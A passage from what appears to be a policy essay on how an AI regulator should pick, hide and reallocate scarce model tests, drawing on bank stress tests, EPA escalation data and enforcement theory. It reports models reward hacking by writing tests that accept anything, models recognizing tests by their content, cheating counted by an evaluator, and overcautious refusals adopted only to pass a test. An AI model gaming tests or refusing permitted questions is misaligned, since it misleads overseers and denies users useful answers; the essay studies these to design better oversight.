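| Methods | Simulated customers and a scoring rule | Build similar tests and train on them | The scoring rule before testing, the details later |
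| Test items | The 400 scenarios | Train on the answers | After retiring them |
| Timing | Tests start on March 3 | Run a more cautious version that week | Afterwards, where possible |
| The draw | This round covers deception and three other families | Neglect everything else | Afterwards |

Whether to publish the selection probabilities is the hardest of these decisions. If every probability is high enough to deter neglect, publishing them helps the regulator, because a developer that underestimates its chances of being tested might otherwise skip the work. If some are too low, publishing them shows developers which behaviors they can neglect at little risk. Keeping them secret helps only if developers overestimate them, and developers' estimates will get better.

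Suppose the regulator tests ten models a year, gives every family a selection probability of either 0.1 or 0, and publishes the families it tested but not the probabilities. A family with p = 0.1 has a 35% chance of going untested in the first year, so developers could infer little from its absence. Over three years, that chance falls to 4%, and developers could be fairly confident that the regulator never tests the missing families. If the regulator did not publish which families it had tested, a company that released two models a year would need 15 years to see as many draws, unless it shared information with its competitors.

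Keeping secret which behaviors go untested therefore deters developers for a few years at most. Giving those behaviors a small chance of being tested deters developers for longer, because those who study the record will find that the chance is real.

Test items leak much faster. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can keep a copy of every scenario the auditor sends. In the earlier example, the auditor draws 200 of 9,000 routine deception scenarios and 200 of 1,000 high-stakes ones. If it draws again from the full set for each model, a developer that has had five models tested will have seen about 11% of the routine scenarios and 67% of the high-stakes ones. The most important scenarios leak fastest because the auditor samples them most heavily.

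The problem is worse when scenarios share templates. If all 10,000 scenarios are variations on 20 templates, a single round could reveal every template to the developer, who could then anticipate the 9,600 scenarios that the auditor has not used. To prevent this, the auditor could run the model on computers that the developer cannot monitor, but auditors rarely get that much access. The auditor could instead require the developer to delete its logs, but deletion is hard to verify. Without either safeguard, the regulator has to treat each scenario as used up once it has been sent, and budget expert-hours for writing new templates.

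Methods leak in a similar way, though they stay useful for longer. A developer that has seen three rounds of simulated customers asking for refunds will expect a fourth, and it can build its own version. Good tests of its own may help it find real faults, but there is a danger that it will stop looking for other kinds.

Before release, it is almost impossible for a regulator to hide when it is testing a model, because the developer has to hand the model over. Once the model is on sale, the regulator can test it at any time through ordinary accounts, as long as the developer cannot recognize them. A developer can change the model behind its service from one day to the next, so hiding the timing of tests would make it harder to do what Burnat and Davidson's off-audit firm did. It would not help with a model that recognizes tests by their content.

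### Secrecy can discourage useful work

If developers can game predictable tests, a regulator might decide to publish only the standard. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) studies the downsides of such secrecy in banking. Stress tests estimate how much money a bank would lose in a severe recession. Regulators make these estimates with statistical models, and banks have long complained that they can prepare carefully and still fail unexpectedly because they don't know how the models work.

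In Leitner and Williams's theory, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how much the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a noisy estimate. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but that asset is better for society only if it would be worth enough in a crisis. A bank that chooses the risky asset passes the test if the regulator's estimate is above a published threshold. If it fails, it must switch to the safe asset and bear a cost, c.

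If the regulator reveals its estimate in advance, the bank knows whether it will pass. It buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is favorable, even if it knows that the estimate is wrong. That is gaming. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to consider its chance of passing, P. It gains u from the risky asset if it passes, so it will take the risk only if

P × u ≥ (1 − P) × c,

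or in other words if P is at least c ÷ (u + c).

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose u is 4 and c is 6, so the bank needs at least a 60% chance of passing. It is considering three new kinds of loan and can tell them apart.

| Loan | Value to society | Chance of passing a hard test | Chance of passing an easier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | −4 | 20% | 40% |
| Fairly good | 2 | 50% | 70% |
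| Very good | 5 | 90% | 95% |

With a secret hard test, the bank makes only the very good loan, so secrecy prevents the bad loan but also the fairly good one. With a secret easier test, the bank makes both good loans and still avoids the bad one. With a transparent test, the bank makes any loan it knows will pass, including the bad loan 20% or 40% of the time.

| Total expected value to society | Hard test | Easier test |
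|---|---|---|
| Regulator reveals its estimates | 4.7 | 4.55 |
| Regulator keeps its estimates secret | 4.5 | 6.15 |

In this example, secrecy is slightly worse than transparency if the regulator must use the hard test, and much better if it can make the test easier. Leitner and Williams proved more generally that if the regulator can freely adjust the threshold, full secrecy is always better than full transparency, because secrecy then gives the bank a reason to act on what it knows about its own risks.

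They also found reasons to disclose some information. The regulator could tell the bank only whether the regulator's estimate is above or below a cutoff. A bank that hears "below" will be more cautious, so the regulator can discourage bad investments without making failure as likely, but a bank that hears "above" will take too much risk. Leitner and Williams found that partial disclosure with a hard test works best when the bank is very eager to take the risk, and secrecy with an easy test works best when it is less eager. Full transparency can be better than secrecy if the regulator must apply the same threshold to banks that differ enough from one another.

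The AI equivalent of the abandoned loan is a useful ability that a developer removes for fear of failing a test. A developer that knows only that the regulator tests for help with biological weapons might train its model to refuse every question about viruses, including those from doctors and students. The model would pass, but the public would lose useful answers that the regulator did not intend to forbid.

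Making the test easier is less attractive here than in banking. It works in the theory because the fear of failing keeps the bank away from bad loans, which requires the loss from failing to be large compared with the gain from passing. If u in the example were 40 instead of 4, the bank would need only a 13% chance of passing and would risk making the bad loan even with the hard test. A developer racing to release a valuable model may be in that position. For the most dangerous families, the regulator would do better to keep the test hard and reduce developers' fear of failing by explaining what it does not count as a violation. It could also test for unnecessary refusals and publish the results, which would give developers a reason to avoid excessive caution.

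The theory also assumes that the bank knows its own risks perfectly. But a developer often doesn't know, for example, whether its model would sabotage code, so secrecy cannot make the developer act on knowledge it lacks.

### The Federal Reserve opens its models

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, recently chose to be more open about its annual stress test. The test uses 21 component models to project large banks' losses and revenues over nine quarters of an imagined crisis. The projected fall in a bank's capital ratio, plus four quarters of planned dividends, determines how much extra capital the bank must hold, so the models help set the bank's capital requirement instead of only checking whether the bank meets it.

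The Federal Reserve used to publish only part of this information. In December 2024 it announced changes to the test, and banking groups sued it the same month to get more transparency and a say in how it sets the rules. In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the equations, variables and coefficients of every model. The public would be able to comment each year on the crisis scenarios and on any major change to the models, and the Federal Reserve would have to answer substantive comments on a model change before making it.

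The board adopted the reforms on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will also average each bank's two most recent annual results. The averaging starts in 2028 so that it uses only models the public has been able to comment on, according to a Chinese-language news report by 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without much effect on their overall level.

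In its proposal, the Federal Reserve argued that openness would make it more accountable and increase public confidence that the stress test was fair. It said outside experts could find mistakes in the models, banks could plan ahead, and investors could judge a bank's risks more accurately. Miran, one of the governors who supported the plan, pointed out in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that the test had never faced the scrutiny that comes with disclosure. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, also appealed to due process and said capital requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny" (RegReport, *Fed opens stress tests to public comment*, 2025).

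Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the reforms, warned in September that they would substantially weaken the test and leave banks less able to withstand a crisis. A year earlier, Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, expected banks to move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and to use temporary measures to look safer than they are. He also expected banks to object to whatever raised their requirements and keep quiet about errors in their favor, so each round of comments would tend to weaken the test. Banks might also put less effort into their own risk models and copy the official ones, which could lead many of them into the same mistakes.

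Barr also worried that a yearly round of public comment would make the models slow to change. There was some evidence for this within months. In February 2026 the board decided to leave banks' existing capital buffers in place until 2027, when it might be able to use models that reflect public comments, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* because the board would usually have updated the buffers with the 2026 results. A delay of a year or more would be much worse for an AI regulator, whose tests may be out of date within months.

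Nobody yet knows how much gaming the reforms will cause. According to Barr, the 2025 proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much. He calculated that three groups of revised models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. But that figure reflects the effect of less cautious modeling, not of publishing the models, and the board expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of it.

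His point about reversibility applies most directly to AI. The Federal Reserve cannot make banks forget a model it has published. An AI regulator that is unsure whether to publish a layer should therefore keep it secret at first, since it can publish later. Publishing is also riskier for AI test items than for stress-test equations. A bank has to buy or sell real assets to exploit an equation, whereas a developer can easily add published scenarios to its training data.

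Barr preferred to stop using the stress test to set capital requirements. Banking Dive reported that he would have raised those requirements separately and kept the test as a flexible tool for supervisors. An AI regulator could divide its work similarly. It could attach penalties to tests with a published scoring rule and use secret, experimental tests to look for new problems, which developers would have to fix but would not be fined for. The experimental tests would deter neglect less, so the regulator would still need enough tests with penalties.

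### Proving that a draw was honest

A secret draw is hard to trust. If the regulator announces that it drew cybersecurity at random for the third time in a row, the developer may suspect that someone chose it deliberately. Outsiders may instead suspect that the regulator spared a favored company the hardest tests. The weighted estimates described earlier are also wrong if staff quietly replace an inconvenient draw.

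The regulator can settle these doubts without revealing the draw in advance. Computers make random selections from a seed, a starting number that determines the result, so anyone with the same seed and the same program gets the same four families. The regulator can commit to its seed with a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of characters. In practice, nobody can work backward from the string to a long random input, or find a second input that produces the same string.

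A simple procedure would look like this:

1. The regulator publishes a numbered list of the families, their selection probabilities, and the program that will make the draw.
2. It generates a long random number, keeps it secret, and publishes the hash.
3. It names a future public event that will produce another random number, such as next Friday's national lottery.
4. After the lottery, it combines the two numbers into a seed, makes the draw in private, and runs the tests.
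5. Once testing is over, it publishes its secret number. Anyone can then check that the number matches the hash, and rerun the program to confirm the draw.

The lottery stops the regulator from trying seeds until it finds one that selects the tests it wants, and only then publishing the hash. Without the lottery, a regulator that wanted cybersecurity among its four tests would need about ten attempts if each family had a selection probability of 0.1. There are 91,390 ways to choose four families out of 40, so a computer could find a seed that selects an exact set of four in moments. Nobody could detect either manipulation from the published hash.

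Without the secret number, the seed would come from the lottery alone, and the developer could run the published program on Friday night and learn the draw as soon as the regulator did. The number also has to be long, so that the developer can't find it by trying every possibility. For the same reason, publishing only a hash of the four chosen families would reveal them, because the developer could hash all 91,390 combinations and look for a match.

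The regulator could still abandon a draw it disliked and claim to have lost the number. It should publish every hash in a dated public register, allow only one per round, and explain any failure to reveal a number. It also needs a new secret number for each round, because revealing a reused one would give away future draws. If it wants to keep some selection probabilities secret, it can publish a hash of those too and let an independent inspector check them.

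The same method works for scenarios. Before the developer hands over its model, the regulator can add a random number to each scenario in its bank, to prevent guessing, and publish a separate hash of each one. Later, it can reveal the 400 scenarios it used and prove that it did not write them after seeing the model, while the other 9,600 stay secret. The developer should also publish a hash of the model file before the draw. This would show that it did not retrain the model after learning which families were drawn, provided that someone can check that the file matches the model on the developer's servers.

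This removes one reason for distrust at almost no cost and uses none of the testing budget. It does not prove that the probabilities were sensible or that the tests were any good, and it cannot stop a staff member from telling the developer about the draw.

### Do developers have a right to know?

The fair-notice objection holds that a government should not punish a company under a rule the company could not have known. Bowman's appeal to due process is a version of this. Taken literally, the objection might seem to rule out all secret tests.

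A regulator can keep its draw of which behaviors to test secret and still give developers fair notice, because the draw affects their chance of getting caught, not what is forbidden. A driver who knows the speed limit has fair notice even without knowing where the police are parked. In the same way, a developer that knows its model must not deceive users has no right to learn in advance whether the regulator will check for deception this month.

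The objection is much stronger when the test determines what the standard means. That was true of the Federal Reserve's models, because a bank's capital requirement was whatever the models produced. It can also be true of AI tests. Suppose a developer violates the standard if its model deceives users in more than 4% of cases. In the earlier example with 400 scenarios, the raw failure rate was 5.5% and the weighted rate was 1.9%. The model would fail under the raw rate and pass under the weighted rate, so a developer that did not know which rate the regulator used could not know what the law required.

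Judgment calls in scoring can have the same effect, as they did when METR had to decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. In a test for deception, the regulator would have to decide whether a model that leaves out an embarrassing fact has deceived the user, and it should tell developers its answer before it fines any of them.

A regulator should therefore publish everything that determines whether an answer counts as a violation and how many violations are too many. This includes the scoring rule, the weights, the limit, and enough worked examples to show how the rule applies to borderline cases. Retired scenarios make good examples, since developers have probably seen them already. The regulator can still hide the new scenarios and the draw, because these affect only what it tests. When it changes the scoring rule, it could require developers to fix violations that only the new rule catches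 but not fine them for those violations, at least for the first round.

A developer also needs a way to dispute a result. To do this, it must see the scenarios its model failed and the reasons for each score, so every appeal will use up some test items. In the example, the model failed 22 of the 400 scenarios, so the regulator would have to replace at least those 22, and probably the templates behind them, before testing the developer's next model. If the developer already has all 400 in its logs, the appeal reveals little beyond the scoring, and the regulator has no good reason to refuse it.

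## Moving effort in response to findings

A regulator that tests ten models a year, with four slots for each, gets 40 results a year. It can use each result to decide where the next slots should go, in a loop with four steps:

1. The auditor tests the families that the regulator has drawn for this model.
2. The regulator records each result, the family's selection probability, the version of the test, and whether the auditor was able to finish it.
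3. It updates its estimate of q, the probability of a violation, for each family.
4. It recalculates the risk scores and sets the selection probabilities for the next model.

### Updating one estimate

Suppose experts believe that some family fails in 5% of models, and the regulator gives this belief the weight of 20 earlier trials. The belief then counts as one failure in 20. The auditor tests the family in five new models and finds one failure, so the new estimate is

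(1 + 1) ÷ (20 + 5) = 8%.

If all five tests had been clean, the estimate would have fallen to 1 ÷ 25, or 4%. A failure moves the estimate more than a clean test does because the regulator expected clean tests.

The regulator has to choose the weight. The same single failure would raise the estimate from 5% to 12.5% with a weight of 5, but only to 5.7% with a weight of 100. In the earlier table of risk scores, help with biological weapons had a q of 5% and a score of 37.5. Raising q to 8% would bring the score to 60.

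Five trials could also take years. If the regulator tests ten models a year, a family with a selection probability of 0.1 comes up about once a year, so the first of the five results would be several years old when the last one arrived. One remedy is to give old evidence less weight. If the regulator halved the weight of the original 20 trials before adding the new results, the estimate would be 1.5 ÷ 15, or 10%.

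### Exploiting and exploring

A bandit algorithm is a rule for choosing repeatedly among options of unknown value. It has to balance choosing the option that looks best so far (exploiting) against trying others in case one is better (exploring).

Exploiting what is already known can greatly increase the share of inspections that find serious problems. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, give the example of New York City's search for illegally divided apartments, which are a fire hazard. When inspectors followed up the complaints they thought most serious, they found conditions bad enough to order people out in 13% of cases. After the city combined records from several departments to predict where problems were, the figure rose to more than 70%. But neither figure counts the dangerous buildings that inspectors never visited.

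The simplest way to explore is to set aside a fixed share of tests for random choices. Another method, Thompson sampling, explores more where the regulator knows less. For each family, the algorithm draws one plausible failure rate at random from the range consistent with the evidence, and the regulator tests the family with the highest draw. Suppose two families both have an estimated failure rate of 5%, one with the weight of 20 trials and the other with the weight of 200. The first has about a 4.6% chance of a true failure rate above 15%, while the second's chance is far below one in a thousand. The first family will therefore occasionally get a high draw and be tested.

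A regulator would run the same procedure on expected harm instead of failure rates. It would need to calculate each family's selection probability to weight the results, as adaptive bin sampling does. Prioritizing uncertainty may not uncover more violations, just as it found no more tax in the experiment by Henderson and colleagues. Standard bandit algorithms also assume that the options do not react to being chosen, but a developer may well respond to the regulator's choices.

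### Families that nobody tests look clean

Without enough exploration, moving tests in response to findings can reinforce early errors. Suppose that the failure rate across models is 30% for both cybersecurity and flattery. The regulator starts with an estimate of 20% for each, weighted as if it came from five trials, and tests each family once. By chance, the cybersecurity test finds a failure, which raises that estimate to 33%, and the flattery test finds none, which lowers that estimate to 17%. If the regulator always tests the family with the higher estimate, it will keep testing cybersecurity. After ten more tests and three more failures, the cybersecurity estimate is 31%, close to the true rate, but the flattery estimate is still 17%. The regulator's records now show four violations in cybersecurity and none in flattery, even though both families have the same failure rate.

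Even a correct estimate goes out of date. Suppose that with each new model, a safe family has a 5% chance of becoming unsafe, and an unsafe one has a 20% chance of being fixed. If a perfect test shows that a family is safe today, the chance that it is unsafe will be 5% in the next model, 14% after four models, and 19% after ten. If the regulator leaves its estimate at zero until the next test, it may never test that family again.

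In the model by Che and colleagues, a target switches between high and low risk, much as software becomes vulnerable when criminals discover a flaw and safe again when someone patches it. Violations happen only in the high-risk state, and the regulator sees them only while it is monitoring. One kind of regulator ignores its data and relies on the long-run average. Another updates its estimate after every result but monitors only when the immediate harm it expects to prevent justifies the cost. A third also considers what it will learn from monitoring.

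In the long run, the regulator that uses its data shortsightedly does no better than the one that ignores it. As clean results come in, its estimate of the risk falls until monitoring is barely worthwhile, and it eases off. It then collects too little data to learn when the target is safe enough to leave alone, so it never gets the savings the data should have brought. The farsighted regulator keeps monitoring part of the time even when the immediate benefit is less than the cost. It does strictly better than the other two when the risk is neither so low that monitoring is pointless nor so high that constant monitoring is best.

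Other sources of information help the shortsighted regulator. If whistleblowers or victims sometimes report violations that nobody was monitoring for, a long period without reports is evidence that the target is safe, and the regulator can save money by monitoring other targets instead. AI incident reports could provide this evidence for file deletion, but not for deception.

The farsighted regulator also deters more violations, because potential violators know it has its own reason to keep monitoring. Higher penalties reduce violations under this regulator but not under the other two, which respond by monitoring less.

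Both advantages in deterrence disappear if violators can see the same data as the regulator. A developer knows every finding against its own models, so an AI regulator can't rely on its own need for data to deter anyone. It would do better to promise a minimum selection probability for each family and use published hashes to prove it kept the promise. In the theory, a regulator that could make binding promises could deter every violation by monitoring slightly more than the violators' break-even point.

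Che and colleagues suggest that a regulator with many targets rank them by the Whittle index. A family's index is the highest cost at which testing it would still be worthwhile, counting the value of what the regulator would learn. The index tends to fall as clean tests accumulate and to rise again while a family that looked safe goes untested. Under certain conditions, this method is close to optimal for very large numbers of targets, but it may not be for 40.

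### Harsher treatment of past violators

Escalation means testing a target more heavily after a finding against it. One reason to do this is that a past violation predicts future ones. Another is that the prospect of extra scrutiny can deter violations when fines cannot.

The economist Winston Harrington made the second argument in 1988. He wanted to explain why many firms obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups and inspects one more often than the other. A firm caught breaking the rules in the lightly inspected group moves to the heavily inspected one, where fines are also higher. It can return only after an inspection finds it in compliance. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the idea with these numbers,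 among others:

| | Lightly inspected group | Heavily inspected group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection per round | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine per round | 10 | 150 |
| Cost of complying per round | 200 | 200 |
| After an inspection | Violators move to the heavy group | Compliant firms have a 90% chance of moving back |

In any single round, complying costs more than the expected fine, so a firm that considered only that round would violate in both groups. But complying can move a firm from the heavy group to the light group, so a firm that looks ahead complies in the heavy group even though the expected fine there is only 150 per round. If the game has a 90% chance of continuing after each round, a firm that starts in the heavy group and always violates pays 1,500 on average. Complying until it moves to the light group, and violating only there, costs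 it about 877.

Harrington's scheme still leaves many violations. The firm in this example spends about 69% of rounds in the light group, where it always violates. It complies in the other 31%, and the regulator inspects it in about 29% of rounds on average. If the regulator treated every firm alike, with a maximum fine of 300, it would have to inspect 67% of the time to get any compliance.

People respond to the scheme less sharply than the theory predicts. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students play the role of firms for small amounts of money. In the heavy group, with a compliance cost of 200, the theory predicts no violations when compliant firms have a 90% chance of release and constant violations when they have a 10% chance. The students violated 37% of the time in the first case and 49% in the second. The higher chance of release reduced violations, but by 12 percentage points instead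 of the predicted 100.

Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, argued that Harrington's result may not hold without his assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows what compliance costs them. An AI regulator could rely on neither assumption. *Regulatory dealing* suggests another explanation for the same puzzle, which is that an agency may tolerate some violations in return for more compliance elsewhere. An AI regulator could easily make such deals, since one developer is responsible for all 40 families, but outsiders would have trouble telling a sensible bargain from favoritism.

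Escalation also works only if the developer cares about future rounds. With the numbers above, a compliant firm in the heavy group has a 45% chance of leaving each round, so it takes about 2.2 rounds on average to leave. For a company that releases two models a year, that is roughly a year of extra testing.

### Escalation under the Clean Air Act

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) escalates in much the same way. It labels a plant a violator after an inspection or the plant's own report shows a violation, and labels serious or repeat offenders high priority violators. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) examined more than 100,000 industrial plants from 2007 to 2013.

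| Status of the plant | Inspected in a given quarter | Average fine per quarter | New violation in a given quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | 0.3% |
| Violator | 23.4% | $610 | 3.2% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 9.3% |

High priority violators had about 29 times as many new violations as compliant plants but less than five times as many inspections, so extra inspections alone probably do not explain the difference in violations.

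One Texas oil refinery shows how the system works. In 2011, someone closed a valve that should have been open, and a pipeline leaked benzene and other chemicals. The EPA classified the refinery as a high priority violator. When the refinery had another small release in 2012, of a kind seen there before, the regulator doubled the fine because of that status. The extra scrutiny ended in 2013, after the refinery made two investments to reduce pollution.

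The published version of *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the effect of escalation using a model of how plants decide whether to invest in cleaner equipment, fitted to the data. It simulates a policy in which violators and high priority violators pay the same fines, and high priority status carries no cost of its own. Under that policy, damage from pollution would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and the EPA would have to raise fines by 519% to keep pollution at its current level. Escalation requires less in fines because plants that can fix their problems cheaply do so while fines are low, and the regulator can reserve heavy fines for those that don't.

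This is strong evidence for escalating penalties but much weaker evidence for escalating tests, because the simulation changed only the fines and the cost of being a high priority violator. It kept the EPA's inspection policy for each status the same. The size of the effect also depends on how much plants differ. When Blundell and colleagues assumed in their working paper that all plants faced the same costs, ending escalation raised pollution damage by only about 21%. Escalating more than the EPA already did would have added little, since doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced the damage by about 3%.

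The EPA data also give a reason to retest after a developer says it has fixed a problem. Only 49% of high priority violators that invested in a fix were back in compliance the next quarter, and 25% were still high priority violators.

Escalation uses up slots that other families need. Suppose a regulator has four slots for 40 families, so each family starts with a selection probability of 0.1, and the regulator raises a family's probability to 0.5 after a finding. With one escalated family, the probability for each of the others falls only to 0.09. With five, it falls to 0.043, and with eight it falls to zero, so the other 32 families go untested. The regulator therefore needs a cap on the share of slots that escalation can take and a rule for when escalation ends. It also can't rely on escalation alone, because a developer that avoids the first finding never triggers it. The firm that knew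 the schedule did this in Burnat and Davidson's simulation.

### Punishing one violator at a time

Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer argued in 2009 for concentrating punishment instead of spreading it evenly. In their abstract, reproduced in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), they contrast this with random or "equal opportunity" enforcement. Kleiman used a two-person example to explain the reasoning in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009).

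Al and Bob must each obey a rule, and obeying costs each of them $10. The penalty for breaking it is $15, but the authority can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has a 50% chance of punishment and an expected penalty of $7.50, which is less than the cost of obeying. Al moves first. He knows that if he breaks the rule, Bob will too, so both break it and the authority punishes one of them every round.

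Now the authority announces that if both break the rule, it will punish Al. Al would face a certain $15 penalty for breaking it, so he obeys. Bob would then be the only violator and certain to be punished, so he obeys too. Each round used to have two violations and one punishment, and now has neither, without any new resources. The same reasoning extends to a longer list of people, because nobody wants to be the first to break the rule. In practice, an authority can concentrate on a few offenders until they comply, then use the freed time to add more. Kleiman's report to the US Justice Department, *When Brute Force Fails*, adds that the authority should communicate its threats directly.

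The argument depends on the authority knowing who broke the rule. In the example, it sees every violation automatically and only its capacity to punish is limited, whereas in AI testing the capacity to find violations is usually limited. If a regulator with one testing slot announced that it would check Al first, it would have to use the slot to find out that Al had obeyed, and Bob could break the rule without being caught.

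Concentration would work better for violations that are discovered without a test. Suppose users have shown that two developers' models delete files without permission, and the regulator has enough lawyers for one case. The regulator could get both companies to fix the problem by announcing which one it will pursue first if neither does. This works only if the penalty is larger than the cost of the fix and the developers believe the announcement.

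### Honest developers attract more tests

A regulator that responds to findings will also respond to problems that developers report themselves. This makes sense as a way to find violations, but it can punish developers for being honest.

Suppose a developer discovers a violation that the regulator doesn't know about. The penalty is $15 million if a test finds it, detection power is 0.8, and the family's selection probability is 0.1. Keeping quiet therefore has an expected cost of $1.2 million. If the developer reports the violation, it pays no fine, but the regulator raises the selection probability of two related families from 0.1 to 0.4. Even with careful work, each of those families has a 30% chance of containing a violation. The extra expected penalty is

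2 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.3 × $15 million = $2.16 million.

A developer that cared only about money would keep quiet. The regulator could change this by waiving fines for whatever the follow-up tests find, as long as the developer fixes it. It could also double the penalty for violations that a developer knew about and hid, which would raise the cost of keeping quiet to $2.4 million, but the regulator would then have to prove what the developer knew.

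Reports can also mislead the regulator about which developer has the worse model. A company that runs 1,000 internal tests and reports ten failures has the same failure rate as one that runs 100 tests and reports one. If the regulator counts only the reported failures, the first company looks ten times as bad. Developers should therefore have to report how many tests they ran as well as how many failures they found.

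The European Commission has said that companies that sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI can count on "increased trust", according to Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The code covers incident reporting. Whether the promise encourages honest reporting will depend on how the Commission treats the first signatory to report something serious.

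### Violations that change shape

A developer that gets caught may also change the violation just enough that the regulator has to find it again. For example, if the regulator finds that a model flatters users with praise, the developer might train away the praise but leave the model agreeing with whatever users say.

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a firm that can redesign its conduct after each penalty. When the law limits the size of penalties, the model has three possible equilibria, or stable patterns of behavior: the firm complies fully, causes harm until the regulator recognizes it and then stops, or keeps redesigning the violation. Better monitoring can move the firm from persistent redesign to stopping once caught, but only if the regulator's investment passes a threshold. Below that threshold, more monitoring can produce more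 cases without reducing total harm.

A simpler example shows why there is a threshold. Suppose flattery earns a developer $500,000 a month. Each time the regulator detects it, the developer pays a $1 million fine and can spend another $1 million to give the flattery a new form. Redesigning is profitable if the new form lasts more than four months, because it must cover both the redesign and the next fine. The original form is profitable if it lasts more than two months, because it only has to cover the first fine.

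| Months until detection | What the developer does | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Redesigns after every finding | One a year |
| 6 | Redesigns after every finding | Two a year |
| 3 | Stops after the first finding | One in total |
| 1 | Never starts | None |

Detecting flattery in six months instead of 12 doubles the regulator's caseload, but users still face flattery all year. Detecting it in three months ends the flattery. If AI tools reduced the cost of a redesign to $200,000, the regulator would need to detect each new form of flattery within 2.4 months instead of four. Jin and colleagues likewise find that the threshold rises when the firm can use AI too.

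They also warn that false alarms can overwhelm the people who review what an AI monitor flags. Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 conversations a week, 20 of which contain violations. It catches 18 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless conversations, which makes about 118 flags in total. Six reviewers who spend four hours on each flag can review 60 a week, so they will find about nine violations. If the monitor caught all 20, they would still find only about ten. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.4% would raise the number found to 18, because the reviewers could then review every flag.

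Updating the rules after each round may not stop firms from searching for new ways around them. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated 80 firms that learn by trial and error how close they can get to a legal limit. When the regulator adjusted the limit and the number of audits in response to what it saw, average harm to consumers fell from 0.202 to 0.194, but firms clustered near the limit about as much as before. A different design, with the same expected number of audits, reduced harm to 0.177 by making audits less predictable and intervening when consumers appeared to be harmed, even if a firm was within the limit. Most of the reduction came from the interventions, since harm was 0.197 without them and 0.179 without the added randomness.

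He chose the simulation's costs and harms instead of estimating them from real firms, so the results show only that such a pattern is possible. They still suggest how to retest after a fix. The auditor should write scenarios from new templates that test for both the specific behavior the last test detected and the underlying harm, such as users making worse decisions because a model agreed with them.

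### Scarce checks inside a training run

An experiment on AI models shows how much it can matter where scarce checks are used. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding answers that pass a check. If the check is weak, the model may learn to pass it without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied how to use a limited number of stronger checks to prevent this.

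In the main setting, a model wrote solutions to programming problems. The weak check could run a test function that the model had written, so the model could pass by writing a test that accepted anything. The strong check ran the problem's real tests. When the audits began, 24% of the model's solutions were hacks.

The model tried each problem 16 times, and training reinforced each answer according to how much better it scored than the other 15. A hack that was the only answer to pass got a boost of 3.75 on the training method's scale, while each passing answer in a group with 15 passes got only 0.25. Li and colleagues therefore audited the groups with the fewest passes on the weak check first, and stopped when they had audited a third of all passing answers. An answer that passed earned 3.5 points and one that failed earned 0.5, while a hack caught by an audit earned −2.5.

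| Which passing answers the strong check examined | Hacks in the last ten of 40 training steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| A third, chosen one by one at random | 46–56% |
| A third, in whole groups chosen at random | 36–52% |
| A third, starting with the groups with the fewest passes | Near zero |

The ranges cover three runs of each method. Targeted audits also needed about half as many strong checks as random audits because hacking soon fell, which left fewer passing answers to audit.

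Targeting failed when the budget or the penalty was too small. Auditing a tenth of passing answers left hacks at 40% and 45% of answers at the end of two runs, while auditing a fifth left fewer than 0.3%. In a separate comparison, the eight groups with the fewest passes were audited at each step. Giving caught hacks the same 0.5 points as an ordinary failure left hacking at 46%, while the −2.5 penalty almost eliminated it.

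In a second setting, with arithmetic puzzles, Li and colleagues also tried random audits with inverse-probability weighting. These audits suppressed hacking too, but the resulting models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new puzzles than models trained with targeted audits. This was partly because the weighted corrections were noisy, a general problem with weighted estimates from a few tests.

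The most useful idea for a regulator is to test the behaviors where the developer gains most from an undetected violation (V in the deterrence formula). Behavior that makes a model more popular or cheaper to train may deserve more tests than its past failure rate would justify.

The comparison has limits, though. The experiment ran for 40 steps on small models in two settings. Its audits changed the model directly through training, whereas a regulator has to influence a company that can plan ahead. The experimenters also had a weak check on every answer, which they used to decide where to look, and a strong check that was reliable and took few resources to run. If the strong check missed some kinds of problems, training could push the model toward them.

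The result also isn't an argument against random testing. Li and colleagues measured how much hacking remained by running the strong check on every training answer, and they did not count those checks against the audit budget. A regulator has to use some of the same four slots for measurement.

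## What a passed or failed test shows

A regulator that reallocates its tests based on earlier results has to judge how much it can conclude from each result. A test slot usually contains many trials, each a single run of one scenario. A model that deceives nobody in 300 deception scenarios may still deceive users in one conversation out of 200.

### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose the model fails at a true rate r and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials are all clean is then

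(1 − r)ⁿ.

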